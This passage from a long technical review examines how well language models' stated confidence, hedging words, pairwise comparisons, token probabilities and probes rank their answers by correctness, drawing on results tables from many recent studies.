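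1. The model is more confident about Canberra than about Brahe. Both questions stood at 1000, so P was 0.5. Canberra gains 400 × 0.5 = 200 points and rises to 1200, and Brahe drops to 800.
2. The model is more confident about Westphalia, at 1000, than about Canberra, at 1200. The chance of this result was 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24, so Westphalia gains 400 × 0.76 = 304 points and rises to 1304. Canberra falls to 896.

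If Canberra had won the second match, as expected, it would have gained only 96 points. Steps this large make the scores sensitive to the latest results, which is one reason to use many matches and, where possible, go through them several times.

A final step rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Brahe gets 0, Canberra 0.19 and Westphalia 1. These numbers only rank the questions, because the lowest-scoring one gets 0 even if the model answered everything correctly. Converting them to probabilities requires recalibrating them on answers marked right or wrong.

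The Bradley-Terry model gives each question a positive strength *s* and puts the chance that *i* beats *j* at *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), so a question with strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating one with strength 1. This is the same formula as Elo's with a change of units, but Bradley-Terry fits all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. A third method, TrueSkill, also tracks how uncertain each score is. For every model, the three methods gave average areas within about a point of each other.

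#### What the comparisons gained

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice collections. They compared the method with direct ratings from 0 to 1 and with a form of self-consistency that samples 15 answers and ratings and combines them. Their main measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which equals one minus AURC, so higher is better. The table gives the best of the three scoring methods for each model.

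| Model | Area: direct | Area: self-consistency | Area: comparisons | AUROC: direct | AUROC: self-consistency | AUROC: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
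| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

On average, comparisons raised the area by 3.5 points over direct ratings and by 1.7 over self-consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, gaining only 1.1 points over direct ratings and losing 0.1 against self-consistency. The researchers attribute this to Sonnet's good direct ratings, but GPT-4o gained more from comparisons even though its direct ratings had a slightly higher AUROC.

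The advantage over direct ratings is solid, because both methods score the same answers and AUROC rises for all five models. It may even be understated, because the researchers broke ties by adding a little random noise to every score. Merdjanovska and colleagues point out that this has nearly the same effect as drawing straight lines between thresholds, which inflates the AUROC of methods with many ties.

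The advantage over self-consistency is much weaker. By AUROC, comparisons win for only two of the five models, and without Llama their average would be slightly lower than self-consistency's. The area, unlike AUROC, also rewards accuracy. This may be why the two measures disagree, since self-consistency also combines the sampled answers and can end up with a different answer from the one the comparisons judge. Comparisons did best in science, while self-consistency tended to win on commonsense questions.

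When GPT-4o judged only which question was harder, without seeing its answers, the area fell from 0.872 to 0.819, just below the 0.840 for direct ratings. Much of its ability to rank its answers thus comes from judging question difficulty, but seeing the answers helps. Asking it to explain each choice lowered the area slightly, to 0.868. Its explanations sometimes included invented evidence and expressed confidence in both answers.

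Making 15 comparisons per question takes 3,750 extra queries for a set of 250 questions, and each query contains two questions and two answers. With five comparisons per question, the gain over self-consistency at the same number of calls was 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama. With 15 comparisons, the gains were 1.8 and 4.9, although GPT-4o gained nothing after the tenth. The method also needs a batch of questions to compare, so it is better suited to sorting many answers than to assessing a single chatbot answer.

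*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) uses the same procedure, with Elo and TrueSkill, to measure the confidence of models that write programs. No later study seems to have retested the procedure against direct ratings and self-consistency, on the same models or on newer ones. A retest would be useful because direct ratings have improved. The four models tested on MMLU-Pro in 2026 reached AUROCs of roughly 0.78 to 0.85 by stating a number, while four of the five older models reached between 0.71 and 0.76 with comparisons, though on different questions.

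## Whether hedging words keep a stable order

Hedges have no built-in order, so a model might write "perhaps" when it is nearly sure and "I believe" when it is guessing. Anyone who read the words in the usual way would misjudge the model's confidence, but a reader who had learned how the model uses each hedge could still rank its answers by confidence, as long as that usage stayed the same across topics. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), Liu and Cohan tested whether models' usage is this stable.

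### Measuring what a hedge stands for

Liu and Cohan gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets, which ranged from obscure facts to school science. The prompt told the models to answer briefly and hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. The researchers then measured the sampling agreement of each sentence in three steps.

1. The model answers the same question 20 more times.
2. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether each new answer is consistent with the sentence.
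3. The sentence's agreement is the share of new answers that are consistent with it. Unclear cases count as half.

The confidence that a hedge *h* stands for is the average agreement of the S_h sentences that contain it:

$$\text{confidence}(h)=\frac{1}{S_h}\sum_{s\,\text{contains}\,h}\text{agreement}(s)$$

Sentences without a hedge form their own category, "no hedge". The analysis excludes hedges that a model used fewer than ten times.

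This measures agreement with the model's own samples, not correctness, so a well-placed "possibly" counts as a mismatch if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. (Liu and Cohan's plots do show that wrong answers tended to carry hedges with lower averages.)

### A two-way split or a graded scale

Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by average agreement within each dataset, then compared the rankings between datasets. With "no hedge" included, the rank correlation averaged 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell for 11 of them, in most cases steeply. These are nine of the models:

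| Model | With "no hedge" | Without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |

A single category can have this much influence because it sits at one end of the ranking. Suppose two datasets share four hedges whose orders are unrelated, but unhedged sentences rank highest in both. With *n* categories in all, the expected rank correlation is 3/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 here, although the hedges have no stable order. With ten shared hedges it would be 0.25. A high correlation may therefore mostly reflect unhedged sentences ranking above hedged ones. Across all 13 models, the simple average correlation drops from 0.73 to 0.39 when "no hedge"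 is removed. The split between hedged and unhedged sentences is fairly dependable, but the order among the hedges is much less so.

Liu and Cohan average the correlations using Fisher's transformation, which may exaggerate them because it gives extra weight to values near 1. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.45 but a Fisher average of 0.63.

For some common hedges, though, the order is steadier than these figures suggest. Liu and Cohan list the averages of six hedges that Qwen3-32B used on every dataset. Here are five of the 11 datasets, from lower to higher agreement:

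| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | AmbigNQ | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On every one of the 11 datasets except SimpleQA, both "probably" and "likely" rank above both "might" and "possibly". The rank correlation for these six words averages about 0.65, compared with 0.27 for all of Qwen3-32B's hedges. Everyday hedges may keep a more stable order than unusual ones, but six words from one model are too little evidence to tell. Liu and Cohan repeated the analysis with hedges that appeared at least 20, 50 or 100 times, but they report those results only with "no hedge" included.

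Many hedges also stand for almost the same confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the hedge averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. When "presumably" and "probably" differ by a point or two, a little noise is enough to reverse their order. A low rank correlation can therefore mean that a model treats its hedges as near-synonyms, which is less harmful than changing the order of hedges that stand for clearly different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan plotted how the averages cluster and found several bands of confidence in the larger models instead of a single cluster.

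Even if the averages keep a stable order, they are a weak guide to any single sentence. On PopQA, "probably" and "possibly" are only about one standard deviation apart. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade. "Uncertain" averaged 0.35 on that dataset, but every new sample agreed with the sentence.

### The same word on easy and hard questions

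The table shows a larger problem when a batch of answers mixes subjects, because sorting by hedging words can then put the answers in the wrong order. "Possibly" stands for a confidence of 0.85 on MMLU, while "probably" stands for 0.66 on PopQA, so a reviewer who checked every "possibly" before any "probably" would check the more confident answers first. For eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a hedge had a correlation of 0.60 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so the same word tended to indicate higher confidence on easier questions.

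A dictionary of a model's hedges is also less accurate outside the dataset it was built from. When Liu and Cohan used the averages from one dataset to predict the agreement of new sentences, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

Telling four models in the prompt that they had "high metacognitive sensitivity" changed the stability of the order only slightly, and it pushed the hedges closer together in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

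### Accuracy by hedge

In an earlier study, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), Liu, Zong and colleagues had seven models answer questions from seven datasets and counted how often each hedge came with a right answer. In their example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times on one dataset and was right 20 times, so they assigned the phrase a confidence of 64.5%.

Ranked this way, the hedges had an average correlation of only 0.21 between datasets. Qwen2.5-32B did best, at 0.37. Even within one subject, the order changed with difficulty. Between an easy and a hard mathematics dataset, the correlation was 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another.

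Some of this instability is noise. An answer is either right or wrong, so the accuracy of a hedge that appears ten times is uncertain by about 23 points, according to Liu and colleagues. But when they kept only hedges with at least 100 uses, the average correlation was still only 0.21.

Within a single dataset, hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages. The team used each hedge's accuracy on one set of questions as its confidence on another set from the same dataset, and the ECE averaged 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the percentages. This procedure gave the hedges an advantage because it recalibrated them but not the percentages. On other datasets, the hedges' ECE rose to 0.18.

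Liu and colleagues also complain that the hedges cover too narrow a range, since a hedge with an accuracy below 10% appeared in only four of 49 combinations of model and dataset. That standard seems too strict, because every question had two to five options, so random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time.

### The evaluation of 80 models

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for hedges. They put questions from MMLU-Pro to 80 models and took three confidence scores from each response: the percentage stated in it, the average probability of its tokens, and a second model's rating of how certain it sounded with the percentage removed. On average, the ratings from the second model, Llama 4 Maverick, beat the other two scores by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC.

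The average hides a pattern. These are the AUROCs of eight of the models, in order of accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Hedges, read by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26.3% | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.599 | 0.539 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
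| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.755 | – | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 0.733 | 0.791 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.6% | 0.776 | – | 0.741 |

Hedges do much better than token probability for weak models, but about the same or worse for many strong ones. Hedges don't always have a lower ECE, either. For GPT-4.1, their ECE was 0.166, compared with 0.074 for token probability.

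Tao and colleagues offer an explanation for the weakest models' high scores that doesn't require those models to be the best at choosing their words. Small models often ignore the instructions, and the second model tends to rate such responses as uncertain. Many of these responses are also wrong, so the scores separate right answers from wrong ones without measuring the answering model's doubt. A comparison with sampling agreement fits this explanation. For Qwen3-0.6B, the second model's scores had a higher AUROC than agreement with ten further samples (0.763 against 0.628), but for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, their AUROC was lower (0.705 against 0.817).

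### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because a good AUROC doesn't require a graded scale. Suppose a model either hedges or doesn't, and its hedges are all alike. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that it hedges and *r* the share of right ones. Counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(w-r)$$

A model that hedged 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would score 0.75 using only one hedging word. For the unprompted models in *Wrong with Confidence*, the formula gives 0.57, close to the reported 0.56. The split that Liu and Cohan found could therefore produce results like those of Tao and colleagues on one benchmark, even if "probably" and "possibly" reversed order on another.

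The prompts matter for the same reason. Liu and colleagues told their models to put one marker of confidence in every answer. That should leave few unhedged answers to stabilize the ranking, and it adds phrases such as "quite sure" that a model might otherwise omit. Their 0.21 is therefore more comparable to Liu and Cohan's 0.39, which excludes "no hedge", than to the 0.73 that includes it. Tao and colleagues asked for hedges only where the model was uncertain, so the presence of a hedge itself indicated uncertainty.

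The studies also score different things. Liu and Cohan isolate the hedging phrase and ignore the rest of the sentence. Llama 4 Maverick was given the question and the whole response, including a short explanation. The required format allowed only a letter on the answer line, so any hedging had to go in the explanation, where muddled reasoning could also lower the score. One example in Llama's instructions names two possible television episodes without using a hedging word and gets a confidence of 0.5.

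This broader reading may help find errors, but it is poor evidence about hedging words. Tao and colleagues checked that Llama ranks phrases sensibly, from "almost certain" down to "highly unlikely", but only on short template sentences about everyday events, not on the long responses it had to judge in the evaluation. They also dropped 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score.

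### Turning hedges into scores

Having a large model score the hedges in every answer is slow and can be costly, so *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* trains a small one to do it. Four chatbots wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and five people rated each of 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100. The small model learned to predict the average rating. Its typical error on test sentences was about 7 points, versus about 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. It scored a whole benchmark in 1.3 seconds.

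The test was easier than real use would be, because people differ much more over ordinary hedges than over the test sentences. The researchers kept only ratings close to the average for the sentence's intended level, which removed about three quarters of the ratings and left sentences on which people largely agreed.

With this tool, the same researchers measured how far an instruction to hedge improves the ranking. These are AUROCs on SimpleQA:

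| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.694 | 0.797 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.527 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 |

The instruction helped every model, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges became far more informative than its percentages, while GPT-5's hedges remained nearly useless. Some of the improvement may come from refusals, because "I don't know" counts as zero confidence. A model that declines the questions it would get wrong can score well without varying its hedges to match its confidence.

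### Training models to hedge by agreement

If a model uses hedges inconsistently, training can give each hedge a fixed meaning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) builds its training examples from the model's own answers.

1. The model answers each of 5,654 questions from PopQA ten times.
2. For each answer, the researchers compute its agreement with the other nine.
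3. They convert the agreement into a phrase: "possible" from 40% to 55%, "likely" up to 70%, "quite likely" up to 80%, "very likely" up to 90% and "certain" above that, with phrases such as "unlikely" for lower values.
4. They add the phrase to the answer and fine-tune the model on the result.

A hedge applies to a particular answer rather than to the question, so different answers to the same question can have different hedges. After training, one model wrote that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. This is an odd way to answer, but the reader learns from it that the model would often name someone else.

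To evaluate the method, Eikema and colleagues rate the decisiveness D of each claim's wording from 0 to 1, based on how people usually read such phrases. The claim's faithfulness is 1 − |D − C|, where C is the agreement. They average this over ten equal bands of agreement so that a model can't score well just by sounding certain on easy questions. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.1 where agreement is 10% and 0.9 where it is 90%, and averages 0.5 across the bands.

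Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training, and 0.55 to 0.59 when a prompt asked them to express uncertainty. Training with a hedging phrase within the sentence raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. Training with the phrase at the end worked less well. For the largest model, the gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

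*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tries a similar method on Qwen3-8B and measures AUROC. It assigns each question one level of confidence, based on how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning, and trains the model on sentences that stronger chatbots wrote to express that level. With a plain question, the AUROC of the hedges rose from 0.479 to 0.577 on SimpleQA and from 0.501 to 0.733 on another collection, NQ-Open. The NQ-Open result matched the 0.725 from sampling ten answers, but the trained model needed to generate only one. The target sentences were written around the correct answer whether or not Qwen knew it, so the training may also have taught it to state things it doesn't know. Eikema and colleagues avoid that risk by using only the model's own answers.

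Both methods rely on sampling agreement, so they miss errors that a model repeats. Eikema and colleagues' procedure, for example, trains a model to label a wrong answer "certain" if it gives that answer all ten times.

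## Whether the ranking reflects the model's own knowledge

A model can rank its answers well just by expressing less confidence on questions that are hard for everyone. For example, it can express more confidence about capital cities than about the death dates of astronomers. This ranking helps someone sort a mixed batch of answers, but it doesn't help them choose between two models or decide which sentence of a long answer to check.

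### Ranking topics and ranking answers

Pooled AUROC can be high even when AUROC is 0.5 within each topic, as in the earlier example of geography and chess questions. Counting the pairs shows where the extra points come from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right, always stating a confidence of 0.9, and 30 of 100 hard ones right, always stating 0.5. Together, the two sets contain 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which form 9,600 pairs:

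| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy set | easy set | 900 | 450 |
| hard set | hard set | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| easy set | hard set | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| hard set | easy set | 300 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

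Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same set. In the example, λ is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31. AUROC is 0.5 for pairs within a set and 6,300/6,600, or 0.95, for pairs between sets.

Each of Bulut's groups consists of a model's repeated attempts at one problem. Most benchmarks collect only one answer per question, which makes λ zero. AUROC on these benchmarks measures only how well confidence ranks different questions, so a high value doesn't show that the model's confidence distinguishes good attempts at the same problem from bad ones.

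Pooling can also make the less useful of two signals look better. Suppose a second signal has an AUROC of 0.70 within each set, and its scores for right answers are distributed the same way in both sets, as are its scores for wrong answers. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.70, which is lower than the first signal's, even though the first signal is useless within each set. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison changes direction when groups are combined.

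Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, used a simulation to test how well confidence can rank answers when it depends only on question difficulty. They assigned each of 100,000 questions a probability of being answered correctly, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used that probability as the confidence in every answer to the question. AUROC was 0.83 and ECE 0.01, even though the confidence ignored the content of the answers. Recent models' stated confidence reached similar AUROCs on MMLU-Pro, so knowledge of difficulty could in principle account for nearly all of their ranking. But the simulation shows only that a model can reach a high AUROC without examining its answer, and a model that knew its own chance of success on every question would still know a lot about itself.

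Studies that collect several answers to each question can separate the ability to rank questions from the ability to rank answers to the same question. Bulut used public data from DeepSeek-R1 to rebuild a predictor of success that uses only the first four tokens of the model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems and 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested four certainty measures based on token probabilities in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), using five open-weight models on competition mathematics and hard science questions. For every model and measure, certainty was better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to the same question. They also found that information about the question's difficulty appears early in a response, while the weaker information about whether the answer is right is concentrated near the end.

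Stated confidence seems to do better. When *Confidence Comes from Experience* compared only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores, stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. This figure could be a little high, because questions with the same score may differ somewhat in difficulty, but it is good evidence that stated confidence carries information beyond general difficulty.

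### A study of self-knowledge in 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked whether models know anything about their own abilities that doesn't apply equally to other models. They tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering facts, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code. Before attempting a question, each model said whether it could answer it, yes or no. For SQuAD, the factual benchmark, they removed the Wikipedia passage containing the answer and asked whether the model could answer without it.

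They first looked for a scale that the models share. If all models place the questions on the same line from easy to hard, and each answers yes up to its own cut-off, then a model with a higher cut-off will answer yes to everything a model with a lower one does, and to some harder questions. Tetrachoric correlation estimates how similarly two models order the questions while allowing for different cut-offs. Factor analysis of these correlations then shows how much of the variation a single scale can explain.

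On SQuAD, one scale explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The pattern was similar but weaker for general knowledge and law. Ranking these questions by confidence gave roughly the same order for each model, and the models differed mainly in their overall level of confidence. The mathematics and code results were less clear, and some violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

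The shared scale was only a moderate guide to which questions the models got right. On SQuAD, a question's position on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale for performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which 10% to 90% of models were confident and 10% to 90% succeeded. They suggest that confidence follows surface cues such as a question's length, vocabulary and apparent complexity. But some of the drop is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which usually weakens a correlation.

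#### Comparing models in pairs

The most direct test of self-knowledge compares two models question by question. If model A is more confident than model B on a question, A should do better on it. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 when they match perfectly. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH, an easier mathematics benchmark.

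Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. A weak model that always says no will look well informed next to a strong model that always says yes, although neither distinguishes between questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

The MATH result came from pairs of one reasoning model and one other model, where the median tau was 0.129. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. Among pairs of two reasoning models, the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

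Moran and Whiting then chose one or two models per benchmark and asked each for its yes-or-no judgement 20 times per question. They compared three predictors of whether the model would answer correctly: how often it said yes, the average of all the models' single judgements, and a simple classifier. The classifier used surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as counts of "maybe" and "wait". These are the AUROCs:

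| Benchmark | Model | Own judgements | All models' judgements | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

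In six of the seven rows, the collective judgement predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement did. The classifier, which had the advantage of training on marked answers, beat the model's judgement in four rows, so the reasoning text seems to contain information that the final yes or no leaves out.

#### Possible replies

Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge narrowly, as a model's ability to assess its capabilities without using them. By this definition, a reasoning model that first solves the problem doesn't show self-knowledge. Users have no reason to care about this distinction, since confidence that comes from trying the problem can still help them find errors. Most studies of stated confidence ask for it along with the answer or afterwards. In the comparisons by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4o ranked its answers better when it could see them than when it saw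 only the questions. A lack of self-knowledge before answering is therefore weak evidence about confidence after answering.

The yes-or-no format may also hide real differences, since a model that gives itself a 55% chance and one that gives itself a 95% chance may both answer yes. Moran and Whiting avoided percentages because models use numerical scales differently, which would have complicated comparisons. They also acknowledge that some questions may be ambiguous or unanswerable without the context they removed.

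Models might also have information about themselves that they don't express. Researchers look for it by training probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether it will answer correctly. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe of the model's own activations with probes of other models given the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

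Ashuach and colleagues point out that this comparison can hide self-knowledge, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe that predicts whether Gemma will succeed is therefore usually right about Llama too. On questions where only one of the two models succeeded, probes of a model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions, for all three models and all three datasets, but had no advantage in mathematics. Perhaps a model's activations show whether it has retrieved a particular fact, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be read equally well from any model's activations.

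*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that, after fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama would be right. That doesn't rule out self-knowledge in Llama, because a stronger model may make up for its lack of inside information by judging questions and answers better.

Agreement between models explains Moran and Whiting's result less convincingly, since their paired test depends on questions where the models differ. Their result more likely conflicts with that of Ashuach and colleagues because one team used what models said and the other used their activations. A model may have a small amount of self-knowledge about facts that doesn't affect whether it says yes or no when asked if it can answer. Until better evidence appears, engineers should expect little benefit from sending each question to whichever of two equally accurate models says it can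 answer.

### Plausible wrong answers

Even when an answer is in a model's context, the model's confidence may reflect whether the answer is plausible rather than whether it is true. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They inserted an answer where the model would normally write its own, and had the model generate only the probability that the inserted answer was correct.

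An answer taken from a different question got an average confidence of 18%, so the models rejected obvious mismatches. But the right answer got only 5.6 points more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The right answer got higher confidence in 32% of these comparisons, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. Counting each tie as half a win, it won 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. When the same models rated their own answers across different questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70.

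The two figures aren't fully comparable because the paired test could use only questions that at least one other model had got wrong. Those questions were probably harder than average, and no confidence signal can pick out the right answer if the model doesn't know it. Still, one would expect this gap if much of the ranking came from the difficulty of the questions. The gap also matters in practice, because a chatbot's errors are usually plausible answers rather than obvious mismatches.

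Confidence also depended on how familiar an answer looked. On TriviaQA, confidence was 11.4 points higher for the standard form of a right answer than for another accepted form. The standard form matched what the model would have written in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the right one.

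Xia and colleagues give an example from a larger model, Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. When asked for the genre of the sitcom *Amen*, it stated at least 85% confidence in every answer shown, including drama, rap, rock and reggae. Across nine models, stated confidence changed less when the answer's meaning changed than random numbers would have.

### Whether rewording changes the order

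If stated confidence measured something stable inside a model, different ways of asking for it should put the same answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They drew 500 questions for each model from each of six groups: popular and obscure facts from PopQA, hard facts from SimpleQA, school arithmetic, and easier and harder problems from MATH. They asked for confidence in three ways:

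- as a whole number from 0 to 100
- as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- as a choice to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing

Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating numbers, labels and the choice to answer as measures of the same thing. The actual correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.25 between labels and that choice.

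The models gave a confidence rating of 90 or more in 87% of responses, which left little variation to compare. A choice between two options also can't correlate perfectly with a finer scale. But these limits don't explain why the models' choices so often contradicted their ratings. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they had given a rating of 90 or more.

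#### Stated confidence, probes and agreement

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence, taken from the five labels, with sampling agreement and with a probe of the model's activations. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of them correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
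| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement had the worst calibration but the best Brier score, and its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. The highest possible resolution at this accuracy is 0.202. Agreement reached about 31% of that maximum, and stated confidence reached about 16%. After recalibration, stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy, much like the flat scores in the ten-answer example.

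Differences in difficulty probably contribute to these resolution figures too. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question group, which moves all the signal's scores towards the accuracy of that combination. This raised the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, an increase they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty. Stated confidence may therefore separate answers within one group even less well than 0.032 suggests.

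The probes were trained to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether ten sampled answers would vary more than usual. They didn't predict correctness. For factual questions, they began to work after an average of 7% of the model's layers, compared with 28% for mathematics. The evidence for this difference comes mainly from a follow-up that the researchers designed after seeing their first results.

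In nine of the 11 factual comparisons, the probe at the first layer where it worked did no better than a much simpler "bag of words" classifier, which used only the words in the question, weighted by how distinctive they were and ignoring their order. Certain words may be enough to identify the kind of question a model answers inconsistently. At its best layer, however, the probe had a higher AUROC than the word-based classifier in all 11 comparisons, by 0.07 on average. Choosing the best of 21 layers inflates that advantage somewhat, but the activations may well contain more than the question's wording.

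Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and its small versions are far behind current models, so these correlations may not apply to the best models of 2026. Xia and colleagues tried seven ways of asking for confidence and found that larger models such as GPT-4o gave steadier scores than small ones. But even GPT-4o's confidence in one unchanged answer ranged from 5% to 95%. They measured steadiness by the spread of an answer's scores across prompts, which also grows when a prompt shifts every score equally and leaves the ranking intact.

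#### Token probabilities depend on the prompt too

Kim and Kang fixed each answer and varied only the text before it. The average AUROC of the answer's token probability rose from 0.568 when that text was the bare question to 0.757 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking improved in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same answers, so it ranked them better than token probability did in the first case and worse in the second. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Anyone who plans to rank answers by token probability should therefore test it with the exact prompt the system will use.

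### Ranking the claims inside one answer

Someone who asks a chatbot for a biography gets many claims in one answer. Ranking these claims holds the question fixed, but some facts about a person are still better known than others.

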